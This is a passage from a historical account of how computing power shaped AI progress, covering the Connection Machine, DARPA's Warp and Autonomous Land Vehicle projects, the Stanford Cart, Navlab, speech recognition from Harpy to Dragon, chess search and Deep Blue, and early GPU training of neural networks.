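Roland said DARPA had blindly followed its researchers into a dead end by buying the machines. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the purchases, answered that DARPA had simply bought what people asked for. Roland's verdict is a little harsh, because many researchers in 1984 would otherwise have had to share a crowded central computer, and a Lisp machine served its user well for at least two years. But anyone who expected workstations to keep improving could have foreseen that the advantage would be short.

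### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT, proposed a far more radical computer in 1981. In an ordinary computer, one processor fetches data from a large memory a piece at a time, so most of the memory is idle at any moment. Hillis wanted to split the memory into many small pieces and give each its own very simple processor. A conventional computer would broadcast each instruction to all the processors, which would run it at the same time on their own data. A network would let any two processors exchange messages.

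He called it the Connection Machine and designed it to search large webs of linked facts, but it also suited pictures. The full version had 65,536 processors, enough for one at every point in a 256 by 256 picture, the size Moravec had used for his 1976 estimate. The machine could smooth such a picture by having every processor average its point with the neighbouring points at the same time.

In 1984, DARPA agreed to pay Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, $3 million for a prototype with a quarter of the full machine's processors, and later another $1.65 million for the full version. The company finished the prototype in May 1985, six weeks early. It had kept the risk low by using cheap, fairly slow chips that needed only air cooling. Researchers used the machines to simulate fluid flow, and the company's own scientists explored using them to search large collections of text. Both tasks apply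 the same operation to many pieces of data.

In 1992, during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, Moravec tried to run one of his robot programs on a CM-2, a model introduced in 1987. The program, which turned sensor readings into a map of the robot's surroundings, was less suited to the machine's design. It had to line up two grids of data in one position after another, and the processors lost most of their speed waiting for data from each other.

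Moravec tried about half a dozen ways of arranging the work on 4,096 processors. He told Hanson that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, or about 10,000 useful instructions per second from each processor. Two workstations like the 20-MIPS one on his desk would have done the same work more cheaply and with much less trouble.

This was a single program, run on a sixteenth of a full machine's processors. Moravec said that other users had the same experience, but he gave no figures. The CM-2 was also a five-year-old design by then. If workstations had doubled in speed every 18 months, one from 1987 would have run at about 2 MIPS, and 40 MIPS would have been twenty times that speed.

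Thinking Machines sold between 125 and 150 Connection Machines, only about a tenth of them to commercial customers. Many seem to have stood idle because they lacked software. One computer science student said that the road to programming such machines was "littered with the bodies of graduate students". DARPA had also shifted its interest from AI to scientific calculation, and Hillis pursued ever faster arithmetic. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994.

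### How large a head start a special machine needs

Moravec had seen this happen before in robotics, where groups had spent decades building cheap special-purpose computers for vision. He said it always took "five years or so" before the hardware and its compilers worked well enough to use. By then a general-purpose computer offered the same power for less.

His observation leads to a simple rule. While a special machine is under development, ordinary computers keep doubling in speed per dollar, so to break even it must start with an advantage of:

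2^(years until it is usable ÷ years per doubling)

With a five-year delay and a doubling every 18 months, that is 2^(5 ÷ 1.5), or about ten.

| Ordinary computers double every | Advantage needed if usable after 2 years | Advantage needed if usable after 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 2 times | about 6 times |
| 18 months | about 2.5 times | about 10 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 32 times |

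A special machine that starts with a tenfold advantage is only equal to an ordinary one by the day it becomes usable. To stay ahead for another three years, it would have to start with a fortyfold advantage. The advantage that matters is speed per dollar on the researcher's own program, which can run far slower than the speed in the manufacturer's brochure.

The rule depends on the special machine's design staying the same. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who joined the exchange with Hanson, agreed that special hardware had usually been more trouble than it was worth. But he pointed out that other industries widely bought chips with reprogrammable circuits, so he expected these chips to improve about as fast as ordinary processors. A special machine built from them could keep its lead. He guessed that someone could reproduce the chess hardware in IBM's Deep Blue this way for less than $6,000.

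Moravec accepted the point and added graphics chips as another example, but warned that such advantages might not last. Sales to ordinary computer users could pay for frequent redesigns of graphics chips, whereas the Connection Machine had a far smaller market to fund its development.

### Warp and the Autonomous Land Vehicle

Carnegie Mellon's Warp, another Strategic Computing project, became usable sooner. Data moved through a row of ten processors like cars on an assembly line, with each processor doing a different operation. This arrangement suited pictures and radar signals, which arrive in a steady stream.

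Work on Warp under the programme began in October 1983, and General Electric delivered the first commercial version in April 1987. If computing performance doubles every 18 months, a machine that takes three and a half years to deliver needs a fivefold initial advantage to match its competitors on arrival. The designers used a new commercial chip for arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, so Warp benefited from some of the industry's general progress. With Intel, they then developed a version that put each processor and its memory on a single chip. The first two of these machines, with 64 processors each, arrived at a Navy laboratory in 1990.

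Warp was intended partly for the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot that the defence company Martin Marietta built for DARPA. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the computers of 1983 managed 30 to 40 million. If ordinary computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they would take 12 to 18 years to become the required 250 to 3,300 times faster, but the first demonstration was due in May 1985.

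Martin Marietta met that date with equipment it could buy immediately, a simple image processor and several small Intel computers. The vehicle followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, about 3.5 kilometres per hour. Moravec's cart at Stanford had averaged about four metres per hour, though it had the harder task of avoiding obstacles. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle crossed open country on a route its own software had planned. That November it averaged 14 kilometres per hour on the road, against a target of 10, and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 kilometres per hour.

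These results came from programs that worked only in particular conditions. Shadows, tracked-in dirt and low autumn sun caused errors in the software that looked for the edges of the road. One method assumed flat ground, and another coped with hills but failed on bends. A third could handle both, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, so the engineers had to postpone it. More computing power would have solved that problem, but dirt and glare also required better ways to recognize a road.

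The vehicle received its Warp computers only in the summer of 1987. The day after the November demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers came to review the project. One of them, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, complained that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to combine for the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the remaining targets and kept the vehicle as a test bed for other researchers, but few used it. The Army had shown little interest in the project, and DARPA cancelled it in April 1988.

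## 1976 to 1997: what more computing power did for vision, speech and chess

Robot vision, speech recognition and computer chess all need a lot of calculation, but researchers in the three fields had very different computers. Moravec's cart at Stanford depended on a computer shared with dozens of other people. Speech researchers had $15 million from ARPA, and some later worked on IBM's mainframes. Chess programmers borrowed supercomputers. These differences make the three fields a rough natural experiment. If a lack of computing power was holding AI back, each field should have improved when its researchers got faster machines.

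### The Stanford Cart

Rod Schmidt, a graduate student, wrote the first program to drive the cart by computer. It ran on the PDP-6 and only followed a wide white line, yet Moravec recalled that it taxed the computer and worked only occasionally. According to Stanford University's *Stanford Cart*, Schmidt eventually got the cart to about 1.3 kilometres per hour on a PDP-10, under controlled lighting. Moravec later wrote a program that kept the cart straight on a road by tracking points on the horizon. Each step took at most 15 seconds of PDP-10 time and could cover many metres. Avoiding obstacles took 10 to 15 minutes per metre, even on the faster KL-10.

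Much of this extra time went into making the cart more reliable. Moravec first tried to estimate how far away objects were using pictures the cart took as it rolled forward, but 10 to 20 percent of the steps gave a wrong answer. Even at 10 percent, the chance of getting through 20 steps without an error is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. He then noticed that his pet lizards swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly, and he built a mechanism that slid the camera sideways. Near objects shift more than distant ones between two camera positions, so the size of the shift gives the distance. With nine pictures, the program had 36 pairs to compare instead of one, so a few bad matches no longer spoiled the result.

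The complete system was ready only two weeks before the laboratory moved out of its building in 1979, and Moravec spent the first week fixing bugs. Runs took three to five hours, and the battery lasted five at most. The KL-10 had enough spare capacity only between two and six in the morning on some nights, and on some weekend mornings. In the final week he made three full runs. The two indoor runs were nearly perfect, though he had to stop one early because the battery was fading and other users were returning. On the outdoor run, the cart hit a cardboard obstacle.

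Slow computing contributed directly to the outdoor failure, because shadows moved by up to half a metre between steps and the program tended to track their sharp edges. But the camera also coped badly with white cardboard in bright sun, and the program had a mistake in how it discarded bad matches. It did not use its prediction of how far the cart had just moved. When Moravec later added the prediction and reran the program on the outdoor pictures, almost all the errors in the cart's estimate of its position disappeared, with very little extra computing. He might have found the mistake in time if he had had more than a week for test runs.

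Better equipment would have helped too. The program spent about a third of its running time getting good pictures from a poor digitizer, the device that turned the television signal into numbers. It spent perhaps half of the rest on simple operations on large arrays of numbers, which an add-on processor could have done much faster. Removing both would have made the program three times as fast, and also doubling the efficiency of the remaining code would have made it six times as fast. Moravec estimated a factor of five in practice, which would have cut a five-hour run to one hour.

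The cart project also lacked money for parts much cheaper than a computer. Schmidt spent 18 months building the cart's television transmitter, and Moravec spent another nine repairing and replacing it. A commercial transmitter cost $4,000, ten times as much as the laboratory had ever spent on the cart's hardware. Buying one would have saved more than two years of work.

None of this would have made the cart practical. It took 10 to 15 minutes to move one metre, which is 900 million to 1.35 billion instructions at the 1.5 MIPS that Moravec gave for the KL-10. To move at one metre per second, a slow walk, the same program would have needed roughly 1,000 MIPS.

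### From a white line to the motorway

In 1997 Moravec arranged thirty years of computer vision results in steps, each needing ten times the computing power of the one below.

| Computing power | What a vision program can do | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MIPS | track a white line or spot | simple real-time trackers |
| 10 MIPS | follow complex grey patches | guided bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
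| 100 MIPS | follow roads | Carnegie Mellon's road trips |
| 1,000 MIPS | sense the rough three-dimensional layout of a space | stereo-vision programs, including Moravec's own |
| 10,000 MIPS | find three-dimensional objects in clutter | programs that pick parts out of a bin |

The highest step was calculated rather than observed. The bin-picking programs took about an hour at 10 MIPS, or about 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS computer would run in about 3.6 seconds. A better program might need far fewer instructions, so the ladder shows the computing power that the methods of 1997 required, not the minimum for the task.

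Evidence for the 100-MIPS step comes from the Navlabs, a series of self-driving vehicles built at Carnegie Mellon. *Robot* (Moravec, 1998) reports that between 1986 and 1996 their computing power rose from 1 to 100 MIPS, their speed from one metre per second to 150 kilometres per hour, and the length of their trips from 10 metres to 5,000 kilometres. Trips became 500,000 times longer with 100 times the computing power. Distance depends on how rarely the program makes a serious mistake, and a faster computer makes such mistakes rarer only if the program has a good use for the extra speed.

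The best-known trip took place in July 1995, when Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in the fifth Navlab, a minivan, as Jochem recalled in *Back to the Future* (Crowe and Jochem, 2015). A program called RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent, using a video camera and a single computer equivalent to a 486DX2. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5*. The hardware and software cost less than $20,000. Ordinary 486 chips had reached 41 MIPS by 1991, so the van's computer probably ran at closer to 50 MIPS than 100.

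RALPH was written for a faster machine, but it also used a new method. By late 1994 Pomerleau felt his previous program, a neural network called ALVINN, had gone about as far as it could. He abandoned it after a new idea came to him during a drive through a snowstorm, and within a few months RALPH matched ALVINN on local roads.

A German group gained more directly from hardware. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* reports that new processors gave its car ten times as much computing power per chip. The car then drove more than 1,600 kilometres under visual guidance, controlling its steering and speed, and reached 180 kilometres per hour on an empty stretch of motorway. The group had also been improving its software for years, so the new processors were not the only reason for these results.

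In 1990, after six years of work, the people who built the Navlabs reported that fast computers sped up research by allowing more pictures and more runs. But early in a project, when they had to try many approaches, ease of use and reliable compilers mattered more than speed. They thought inadequate algorithms were the main scientific obstacle to better perception. Their experience with special hardware probably influenced this view. *The Warp machine on Navlab* (Crisman and Webb, 1991) describes three vision systems that ran on the van's Warp computer, one of them derived from some of the earliest work on robot navigation.

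In his essay *Computer Controlled Cars*, McCarthy had also called the driving programs the most difficult of the necessary tasks and said that the time they would take was very hard to predict. He was right about that, but he also thought a PDP-10 would be powerful enough. The 1995 van had about fifty times the computing speed of a PDP-10 and used it only to steer. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Pomerleau as saying he and his colleagues thought at the time that fully autonomous driving was still 10 to 20 years away.

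### Harpy

Speech researchers received much more money than Moravec did. Lawrence Roberts started ARPA's five-year Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, against the advice of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. According to the National Research Council, he wanted a system to handle 10,000 English words from any speaker. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, proposed 1,000 words on a restricted subject, from a limited number of people in a quiet room. They openly planned around the shortage of computing power, setting this target for a system that would run on a 100-MIPS computer, about a hundred times as fast as a PDP-10.

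Researchers disagreed about how to use knowledge of language. In Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II, separate modules for sounds, words and grammar wrote their guesses in a shared store called a blackboard, where other modules could build on or correct them. Harpy's builders, also at Carnegie Mellon, did most of this work in advance. They combined the permitted grammar, the pronunciation of every word and the ways neighbouring words run together into a single network of about 15,000 points. Each point stood for a short piece of sound, and every route through the network was a permitted sentence.

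Harpy recognized a sentence by matching the incoming sound against the points it could have reached so far. It scored each route and, at every step, dropped those that scored much worse than the best. This method, called beam search, is fast because the program never returns to a route it has dropped. But a cough at the wrong moment can permanently eliminate the correct sentence.

In the final tests in 1976, Harpy had a vocabulary of just over 1,000 words and understood about 95 percent of the sentences. It needed about 28 million instructions for each second of speech. A one-MIPS computer would have taken almost a minute and a half to process a three-second sentence, while the 100-MIPS machine specified in the target would have kept up easily.

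Harpy had nominally met the goals, but DARPA ended the programme without funding the five-year continuation that Roberts had intended. The sponsors and researchers had not agreed in 1971 exactly how to test the systems, and they quarrelled over the results. Some of them, including managers at DARPA, concluded that the programme had failed.

The Harpy program could recognize only sentences that its grammar permitted, and at a typical point in a sentence only about 30 of its 1,000 words could come next. With 30 choices for each word, there are about 24 million possible five-word sentences, compared with a thousand trillion if any of the 1,000 words could come next. The task was therefore much easier than the size of the vocabulary suggested. Faster computers alone would not have let Harpy understand ordinary conversation, because somebody would first have had to write a grammar for ordinary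 conversation.

### From an hour per sentence to a shop product

Another Carnegie Mellon program avoided much of the grammar writing. James and Janet Baker had become interested in speech as graduate students at Rockefeller University, which had neither speech experts nor a suitable computer, so they moved to Carnegie Mellon. James Baker's program Dragon, Harpy's predecessor, used statistics instead of an account of what the speaker was likely to mean. In general terms, a program of this kind looks for the sequence of words with the highest value of:

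P(sounds | words) × P(words)

The first factor is the probability of hearing these sounds if the speaker said those words. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words in that order. "Two" and "too" sound the same, but people say "too" far more often before "late". The program gets the first factor from a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as a series of hidden states, such as the parts of a word, that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. Researchers can estimate all these probabilities from recordings and text, without writing rules.

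The statistics also keep the search manageable. If the probability of a word depends only on the word before it, the program has to store only the most probable sequence ending in each word. For five words from a vocabulary of 1,000, it compares about four million pairs of words instead of a thousand trillion sentences.

The Bakers joined IBM in 1975 and built a system that recognized continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary. It took about an hour to decode one sentence on a System/370 mainframe. For a five-second sentence, that is about 720 times slower than real time. They left in 1979, impatient with IBM's reluctance to sell something simpler, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982.

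For its first fifteen years, Dragon sold only products that required speakers to pause between words. Pauses mark where each word ends, which greatly reduces the searching the program must do. In 1990 Dragon sold such a dictation program with a 30,000-word vocabulary, but few people other than disabled users wanted to talk that way. Late in 1993 the Bakers saw that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous speech, and hired a team to prepare. They released Dragon NaturallySpeaking in July 1997, with a 23,000-word vocabulary. IBM followed in August, and together the two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

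This history fits Moravec's argument well. The Bakers had the central idea in the early 1970s but had to wait about twenty years for a computer that ordinary customers could afford. Yet hardware does not account for the whole improvement. Even if the mainframe had run at only one MIPS, a 100-MIPS personal computer would have needed 36 seconds to do what took the mainframe an hour. The vocabulary had also grown 23-fold, which multiplies the number of word pairs by 529. Researchers must also have made the search much more efficient.

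Speech recognition also needed many recordings, which people had to collect. In 1992 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which understood several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. According to Moravec, its builders had trained it on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. A fast computer made it practical to learn from so many recordings.

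DARPA had returned to speech research in 1984, and this time it agreed on the tests with the researchers beforehand. Groups from several countries took part in yearly evaluations on the same material and quickly copied whatever worked best. The National Research Council noted that this copying may have narrowed the range of methods they tried. The effect of hardware is also harder to isolate, because better machines, larger collections of speech and shared methods all arrived in the same years.

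### How a chess program turns speed into strength

Chess offers much clearer evidence, because players have numerical ratings and a program can play better simply by using extra speed to look further ahead. The program considers its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those and so on, then scores each final position. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking ahead one more move by either player would multiply the work by about 35.

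Alpha-beta search avoids most of this work. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level. If it then considers another move and finds that the first reply it examines wins a knight for the opponent, it can reject that move without examining the other replies. When the program examines good moves first, it needs to search only about the square root of the full number of positions, so each extra level multiplies the work by about six instead of 35.

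Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how much searching an extra level improved a chess computer's play. In the 1970s he had built Belle, a chess computer with circuits laid out like a board, which found all the legal moves from a position in a single electronic step. He made versions of Belle that differed only in how many levels they searched and had them play each other. An extra level added roughly 200 rating points, though the gain was smaller at greater depths. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the points in a match.

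If searching one level deeper takes six times the speed, doubling the speed adds about 77 points. Of the evidence from the three fields, Thompson's comes closest to a controlled experiment, because his programs shared the same chess knowledge. That is also its weakness, because a program that searches deeper may beat a shallower version of itself more reliably than it would beat a person, who has different blind spots.

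### Borrowed supercomputers and Deep Blue

In 1977 a chess program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against players in the two classes below master. It ran on a Control Data Cyber 176, which Moravec described as about 20 times as fast as the computers chess programs had used before. By Thompson's measure, a 20-fold speedup is worth about 1.7 levels, or around 330 points. The classes are 200 points wide, so the borrowed computer alone could have lifted the program by more than one class.

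IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored computer chess after 1960, for publicity that Moravec valued at millions of dollars. Anyone could understand the result of a match, but the public was unlikely to watch a cart take five hours to cross a room. A tournament also needed the computer for only a few days, while a vision researcher needed one every day for years.

A large computer did not guarantee success. In the late 1950s, Alex Bernstein's chess program played very badly even though it ran on the IBM 704, one of the largest machines of its time. Arthur Samuel's program for checkers, a simpler game, ran on the same model. It learned how to weigh the features of a position and beat a state champion.

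Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played world champion Garry Kasparov, combined a small supercomputer with hundreds of chess chips wired like Belle. It examined 200 million positions a second. At Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position, an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match it, while Deep Blue's general-purpose part had about 1,000. The chess chips gave it a 3,000-fold advantage, far more than the tenfold head start a special machine needs to make up for a five-year delay. Because the rules of chess don't change, its designers could improve the same kind of chip for years without a change in research making it useless.

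Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move. If each extra level multiplies the number of positions by six, that is enough to search between 13 and 14 levels ahead, close to the average of 14 that Moravec reported. Without alpha-beta search, the same machine would have reached only about seven levels, and would have had to be about 100 billion times faster to reach 14. The hardware and the search method each made the other more effective, so it makes little sense to credit the victory to only one of them.

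Kasparov lost the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, but then won three and drew two. In May 1997 he lost to an improved version, with one win, three draws and two defeats. Deep Blue's builders credited its speed, a large collection of openings and endgames, and scoring rules they had adjusted with grandmasters' help. They did not claim that it was intelligent.

Moravec charted a rise in computer chess ratings from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. He attributed it to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. If each extra level of search multiplies the number of sequences by six, that increase allows nine more levels. At 200 points per level, those would account for 1,800 of the 1,900 points gained. The match is partly luck, since Thompson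 found smaller gains at greater depths. Some of the ten-million-fold increase may also have come from better programming rather than faster hardware, and only experiments that run old programs on new computers can separate the two.

Moravec also used Deep Blue to support his estimate that the human brain is equivalent to 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue had a thirtieth of that power and played about as well as Kasparov, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power, a third would have sounded plausible too.

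### Limited by speed or by knowledge?

Hanson objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power limited progress in those fields, so if Moravec looked only at them, he was bound to find that faster computers helped. That finding would not show whether speed mattered in the rest of AI, where researchers thought the limit was the amount of knowledge in their programs.

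Cyc is the clearest example of a project that depended more on hand-written knowledge than on computing power. Doug Lenat started it in 1984 to give a computer common sense, such as the knowledge that people stay dead after they die. After about a decade, his staff had spent roughly 100 person-years writing about a million facts and rules by hand, or about 40 per person per working day. As with MYCIN's rules, faster computers did little to speed up the writing.

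Cyc supports Hanson's point that progress in a field need not follow the speed of its computers. It does not show that common sense must always be limited by knowledge, because a program might learn it from examples. Cyc also had no generally accepted measure of success, like a chess rating or the share of words a program recognizes correctly, to compare with the growth in computing power.

Speech recognition weakens Hanson's division between the two kinds of field. In the early 1970s most speech researchers thought their programs needed more knowledge of grammar, the subject and the speaker. The Bakers replaced much of that knowledge with probabilities estimated from examples, so progress came to depend on computing power and recordings. Chess changed in a similar way. Some early programs were designed to imitate human strategy, but programs that searched faster and deeper beat them. Whether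 speed or knowledge is the limit therefore depends on the method as well as the subject. Researchers who chose a field because it seemed to need little computing power may only have chosen a method that could not use more.

Changes within each field are better evidence of how much computing power mattered than comparisons between the three fields. This is especially true of Thompson's chess matches, where only the depth of search varied. Chess had by far the largest computers, yet it reached its goal in the same few years as road following and dictation. But beating the world champion took the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, while the other two tasks took around 100, so the order in which the fields succeeded can't show how much access to computers mattered.

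Moravec conceded part of the objection about knowledge but never fully answered it. He told Hanson that larger AI systems would need much more experiment and data gathering than the field had managed. A university could gather speech data with little equipment or money, but nobody in 1997 had a comparable collection of examples from which a program could learn common sense.

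## 1986 to 2012: neural networks wait for cheap parallel processors

Speech researchers had made progress by replacing hand-written knowledge with probabilities estimated from recordings. Neural networks with several layers can also learn which features of a picture or sound to look for, but this takes a great deal of arithmetic. In 1989, a network that read handwritten digits trained for three days on a workstation. In 2012, AlexNet, a network that recognized objects in photographs, trained for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. Its training took nearly three million times as many operations as the 1989 network's.

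### The arithmetic of training

Each unit in a network multiplies every input by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A layer with M units and N inputs therefore needs M × N multiplications and about as many additions for each example. A computer can process many examples together, and Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, wrote the work of a whole layer as:

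outputs = f(W × X + B)

W is a matrix, or table of numbers, with one row of weights per unit. X has one column per example, B adds a constant for each unit, and f is the simple function. Multiplying W by X takes almost all the computation. Each number in the result depends on only one row of W and one column of X, so separate processors can calculate them all at the same time.

To train the network, researchers usually use backpropagation. The program compares the network's output with the right answer, then works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. Going backwards takes about two multiplications per connection, one to pass the error to the layer before and one to find the change in the weight. Together with the forward calculation, that makes three multiplications and three additions:

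training compute ≈ 6 FLOP × connections × examples × passes through the examples

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues built the digit reader at AT&T Bell Laboratories and described it in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989). Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). AlexNet's layout implies about 720 million connections, far more than its 60 million weights, because the network applies the same weights at many places in the picture.

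| | Digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connections | 98,442 | about 720 million |
| Training pictures | 9,840 | 1.2 million |
| Passes | 30 | about 90 |
| Training compute | about 170 billion FLOP | about 470,000 trillion FLOP |
| Time at 1 MIPS (300,000 FLOP per second) | about a week | about 50,000 years |
| Actual hardware | one Sun SPARCstation 1 | two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards |
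| Actual time | about 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

These figures imply that the workstation did about 670,000 useful operations per second and the two graphics cards about a trillion. AlexNet would not have fit in the memory of a one-MIPS machine anyway, since such a machine typically had about one megabyte. AlexNet's weights take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each.

### What researchers could train in the 1980s

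Few people were working on neural networks when the decade began. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* had proved that networks with only an input and an output layer could do very little. Nobody knew how to train networks with more layers, and according to MIT Technology Review most researchers gave up on the idea. Geoffrey Hinton, who began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, did not give up. He told Communications of the ACM that people thought he was "completely crazy".

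In the early 1980s Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams developed backpropagation, and later learned that others had found it before them. Their 1986 paper in *Nature* made it widely known. They had trained a network on three-word facts about family trees, such as who a person's mother was, and it learned to represent each person's nationality and generation without being given either. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, Hinton recalled that his 1986 Lisp machine ran at less than 100,000 FLOP per second. At that speed the digit reader would have needed at least 20 days. By about 1993, he said, researchers had around 10 million FLOP per second.

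Some useful networks were small enough for these machines. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the mid-1980s, had about 18,600 connections and learned to pronounce English text. ALVINN, the network that steered Carnegie Mellon's Navlabs before RALPH, had about 5,000 connections in a later version, and could learn to follow a road from about five minutes of data from a person driving.

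Le Cun's digit reader was more ambitious. It took a 16 by 16 pixel image of a digit from a US zip code and applied small feature detectors across it, using the same weights everywhere. Because of this sharing, the network, of a type now called convolutional, had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters. It misread 3.4 percent of the test digits. Once trained, it classified more than 30 digits a second on a signal-processing chip plugged into a personal computer. Training took as much arithmetic as reading nearly 900,000 digits.

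The designers kept the number of independent weights small mainly because they had few examples, and a network with too many weights can fit its training pictures without learning to read new ones. A faster computer would not have removed that limit, and it would have done little about the remaining mistakes. When the system could reject doubtful digits, about half of those it still misread had been badly separated from their neighbours, and another quarter were mislabelled.

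Researchers did try parallel machines. In 1989, two Stanford graduate students worked with a computer that had 16 processors, according to *TBT* (2018), a blog post by one of them. They studied two ways of dividing the work, giving each processor either different examples or a different part of the network. They also simulated machines with up to 100 processors.

Around 1990 Intel, AT&T and others built chips specifically for neural networks. Intel's ETANN stored about 10,000 weights as electric charges, while the digit reader had about ten times as many connections. Such chips faced the same problems as Lisp machines. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard wrote in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software".

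### Why processors stopped getting much faster

While ordinary processors kept getting faster, it was reasonable to wait for the next one. The Sun workstation that trained Le Cun's first digit reader ran at 16.67 MHz, according to Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*. By 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues were comparing their results with a 3 GHz Pentium 4, which had a clock rate 180 times as high.

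Chipmakers had achieved this by following a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly:

power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

Capacitance is the charge the transistor moves for each volt. If engineers halve a transistor's dimensions and its voltage, the capacitance halves, the squared voltage falls to a quarter, and the clock can run twice as fast. Each transistor then uses a quarter of the power (½ × ¼ × 2). Four times as many fit in the same area, so the new chip is twice as fast and no hotter.

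This rule, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005, because transistors leak too much current when the voltage is very low. If the voltage stays the same, each smaller transistor uses as much power as before (½ × 1 × 2 = 1), so a chip with four times as many would produce four times the heat. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, noted that processors were reaching this limit and that manufacturers were adding more processors to each chip instead. The machine they used for comparison ran at 3.16 billion ticks a second, barely faster than the Pentium of 2005.

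Chips kept gaining transistors under Moore's law, and the best use for them was to do more things at once, each at a moderate speed. Two processors at half the clock rate can do the same work as one at the full rate, and the slower clock lets them run at a lower voltage. If the voltage drops by 20 percent, they use 0.8², or 64 percent, of the power. But this only helps with work that a programmer can divide up, such as multiplying two large matrices, which can keep thousands of processors busy.

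### How games paid for the hardware

Computer games had already created a mass market for chips of this kind. A 1,280 by 1,024 screen has 1.3 million pixels, and a game may redraw them all 60 times a second, doing the same short calculation with different numbers for each pixel. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, divide this work among many simple processors. Millions of people bought them, so manufacturers such as Nvidia had the money to redesign them often, unlike the makers of the Connection Machine.

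Hardly any of these customers cared about neural networks. The computer scientist Sara Hooker later cited this accident in arguing that the available hardware helps determine which research ideas succeed.

At first researchers had to write their calculations as graphics operations. Oh and Jung stored the weights and the inputs as two pictures, then programmed a Radeon 9700 Pro card to draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. The "colour" of each point in the rectangle was the product of one row of weights and one column of inputs. Their network searched images for text by looking at 11 by 11 patches, and the card ran it about 20 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Turning the data into pictures took nearly 90 percent of the card's time, so the multiplication itself was faster still. Oh and Jung used the card only to run a network, not to train one.

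Steinkraus and colleagues trained a network with two layers of weights on a GPU, but it ran only a little over three times as fast as on the Pentium. Chellapilla and colleagues (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, extended the method to convolutional networks. They copied the overlapping patches of each picture into a large matrix, which turned the whole layer into one matrix multiplication, both forwards and backwards. This also let them use well-tuned routines on an ordinary processor, so part of the improvement came from software alone.

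In 2007 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs in a language similar to C, which many programmers already knew. They no longer had to express their calculations as graphics operations, but they still had to plan how data moved between the computer's memory and the graphics card's, since copying it could take longer than the calculation.

Raina and colleagues solved this by keeping all the weights on the card and sending training examples in large batches. On a GTX 280, which had 240 small processors, their networks learned 12 to 72 times as fast as on a processor with two cores, and the largest networks gained most. One with 45 million weights could process a million examples in 29 minutes instead of more than a day. Training time for a four-layer network with 100 million weights fell from several weeks to about a day. The published networks they listed for comparison had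 at most 3.8 million weights.

The comparison was fair because Raina and colleagues used highly optimized software on the ordinary processor too. But the gain depended on the network's design. When each group of units connected to only one patch of the picture, the GPU had to multiply many small matrices instead of a few large ones, and was only about ten times as fast. Raina and colleagues measured speed rather than accuracy, so they did not show that larger networks would recognize anything better.

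### An old method on a new card

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether deep networks really failed to learn by backpropagation or only needed more training time. Most researchers by then believed that backpropagation could not train a network with many layers from random starting weights, because the error signal shrinks as it travels back through the layers. If each layer passes on half of the signal, about one five-hundredth is left after nine layers. Researchers had therefore turned to more complicated methods, such as training one layer at a time on unlabelled data.

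They used ordinary backpropagation, random starting weights and an activation function from the 1990s (the f in the formula above). Their data came from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Before each pass they slightly rotated, stretched and warped every digit, so the network rarely trained on the same picture twice. A GTX 280 did the network calculations 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

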